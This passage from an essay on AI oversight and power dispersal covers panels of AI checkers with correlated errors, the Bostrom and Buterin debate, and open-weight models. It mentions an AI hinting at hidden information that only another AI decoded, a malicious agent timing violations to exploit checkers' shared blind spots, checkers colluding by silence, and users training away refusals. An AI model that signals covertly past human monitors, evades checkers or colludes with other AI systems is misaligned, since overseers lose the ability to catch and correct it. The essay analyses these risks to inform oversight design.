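An AI system that is willing to report another system's misconduct still has to notice it. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment in which an AI system had bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When someone asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. People missed the hint, but a second AI system understood it. A third system working for the public might have caught the exchange, unless it missed the hint as people did.

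Suppose that five AI checkers examine every action and that any one of them can raise the alarm. Each misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, all five miss only one violation in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Now suppose a shared flaw makes all five miss the same 5% of violations. Together they then miss about one in 20, which is 5,000 times as many. Adding more checkers with the same flaw would make almost no difference. Adding a sixth checker without the flaw would cut the misses to about one in 67, even if it missed 30% of violations.

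This calculation assumes that violations happen at random. A malicious agent that discovered the flaw could time its violations to exploit it, and the checkers might then miss nearly all of them.

Real AI models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli calculated that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges, compared with nearly six for human annotators. People often disagree about such questions, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings, but that doesn't explain why the models agreed so much more than people did.

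Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled the independent information it provided. The small models were much less accurate, but, like the sixth checker in the example, they made different mistakes.

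Better models also tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that people will rely more on AI oversight as models' weaknesses become harder to spot.

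Models that miss the same violations need a different remedy from models that collude to hide them. A model that misses a violation because of a flaw in its training has made an honest error, and a more varied panel of models can help. A model that notices the violation but doesn't report it may be misaligned, and in that case who benefits from its silence matters more.

### Will people have a place in the settlement?

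Rivals can keep each other in check and still do great harm to others. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each worried about the others' growth. They preserved the balance among themselves by taking territory from Poland in three rounds, and by 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state. Equally matched AI systems might similarly agree to divide resources that people need.

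Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* recounts that Michael Anissimov raised a version of this worry in reply to Brin. He argued that people care about being invited to join a society because they evolved in social groups, and that an AI system might not care at all. The post responds that nobody is relying on gratitude, since belonging to civilisation has such great advantages that joining will be the only rational choice for AI systems. *Gaming the Future* adds the economic argument that even someone who is better than you at everything gains by specialising and trading with you.

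The economic argument shows that trade would have some value, but it doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned. It also assumes that a powerful system couldn't take what it wanted more easily than trade for it. Brin's own appeal is more speculative. He hopes AI systems will see that competitive societies have created much more than rigid hierarchies, and will wonder whether hierarchy explains why the universe seems so empty of other civilisations. That would persuade only a system that valued creativity over the very long term.

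People would be in a stronger position if they kept control of something the rivals needed, such as electricity, ownership of the hardware or the final verdict in a dispute. Judging the disputes would take a lot of work, however. If each of the five checkers wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions, and their false alarms are independent, about 4.9% of innocent actions will be flagged by at least one checker. A company whose agents take a million innocent actions a day would have about 49,000 false alarms to judge daily. Its staff would need AI to sort them, which would put them back in the position of Karnofsky's eight-year-old.

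### One holder or a hundred?

Brin's plan also requires many people to have powerful AI, and some of them will be malicious. If each holder of a dangerous system independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious rises from 1% with one holder to 63% with 100. The central dilemma is that spreading AI widely limits what a tyrant can do but also gives more criminals access to dangerous systems.

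The sum that makes a single holder look far safer leaves out how much harm one holder can do when others can resist. Spreading the system multiplies the expected number of malicious holders by 100, so it reduces the expected harm only if resistance cuts the damage each can do to less than a hundredth of what a sole holder could do.

Rival AI systems could plausibly reduce the risk of someone seizing power, but not the risk of someone releasing a virus. People with rival systems could help develop a vaccine, but they couldn't undo the first infections. Hacking falls between the two, because defenders can fix a flaw after the first attack and protect most of the remaining targets.

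The 1% would also probably change with the number of holders. A government could vet one holder much more carefully than 100, but a position of unchallenged power would attract people who want to rule. Five holders could collude more easily than 100, which weakens the case for having a few holders as a compromise.

Expected harm may be the wrong measure. A country can recover from a lot of crime, but a tyrant with obedient AI systems might prevent recovery. Someone who cares most about preserving the ability to correct mistakes could reasonably accept more crime for a lower risk of permanent tyranny. The same reasoning counts against dispersal if one of the crimes could kill most of humanity.

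### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights disperses it completely, because nobody can recall the copies and users can train away its refusals. Suppose the best open-weight models stay about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

If that gap holds for a dangerous ability, a company that keeps the ability behind filters gives defenders about three months before criminals can get something similar without filters. That may be enough time to repair a widely used program, but it is far too little to build vaccine factories. The gap for any one ability could be longer or shorter than the average.

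A small gap between open-weight and closed models helps limit tyrants, because a newspaper, a court or an opposition party can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company can switch it off or secretly change it. But a ruler who has the same model and a thousand times as many computer chips can run about a thousand times as many copies, and so would still have more power. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, and an insider trying to seize power would use those.

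Open-weight models fit badly into Brin's system of identities. A thousand copies of a model could each have their own address but would share the same weaknesses, and nobody running a copy at home has to register it. In an interview for Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin called for a unique digital licence for every agent and for "white hat" AI to fight malicious systems. Refusing to deal with unlicensed agents could stop a fraudster who needs a bank to accept a payment, but it would not stop someone from privately asking a model how to make a poison.

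Open-weight models could still supply some of the variety that panels of checkers need, but the ones Hossain and colleagues tested were small and fairly weak. A model only three months behind the leading ones may well share more of their mistakes.

### Bostrom's urn and Buterin's defences

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that dispersal is safe for every technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

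Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to release nuclear energy, by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Anyone could then have destroyed a city from their kitchen. Most people would never do it, but among billions somebody would. He hypothesises, without claiming to have shown it, that technological progress will eventually produce something like this, and that civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has far more effective policing and global governance. One extreme example he gives is to make everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, monitored by AI. He recognises that a tyrant could use such a system.

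Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather make the world harder to attack. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. An air filter can protect a school from an unforeseen virus, and no future president can use it to find dissidents. Buterin also points to Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult and people kept an unusual amount of local self-government.

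Which position is right depends on whether a defence exists and whether people can deploy it in time. Buterin's approach works well against attacks on software, where one repair can protect millions of computers. It would fail in Bostrom's kitchen scenario, because no building material would save the city. Biology is a less clear case. Filters and vaccines could eventually make most engineered viruses survivable, but deploying them worldwide would take many years, and models may provide dangerous help sooner.

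Bostrom's approach has to succeed every time, and it would concentrate power, which dispersal is meant to prevent. AI makes this worse by lowering the cost of surveillance, as the phone-tracking platform in Mali showed. Brin's rival systems might do some of the watching without a single authority. However, a system that reports misuse of AI has to watch the people who use it, and a report made after someone has released a virus comes too late.

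Buterin has since accepted that defence may not be enough. In an essay of January 2025, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running. Each approval would cover all the chips or none, so no government could use the system to shut down only a rival's chips. The plan would give the world more time to build defences, but it would need much of the international cooperation that Bostrom calls for.

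Both arguments allow different rules for different abilities. A model that helps people find and repair software flaws can do more good the more widely it spreads, if defenders get it early. The case for restriction is much stronger for a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, at least until the filters and vaccines are in place.
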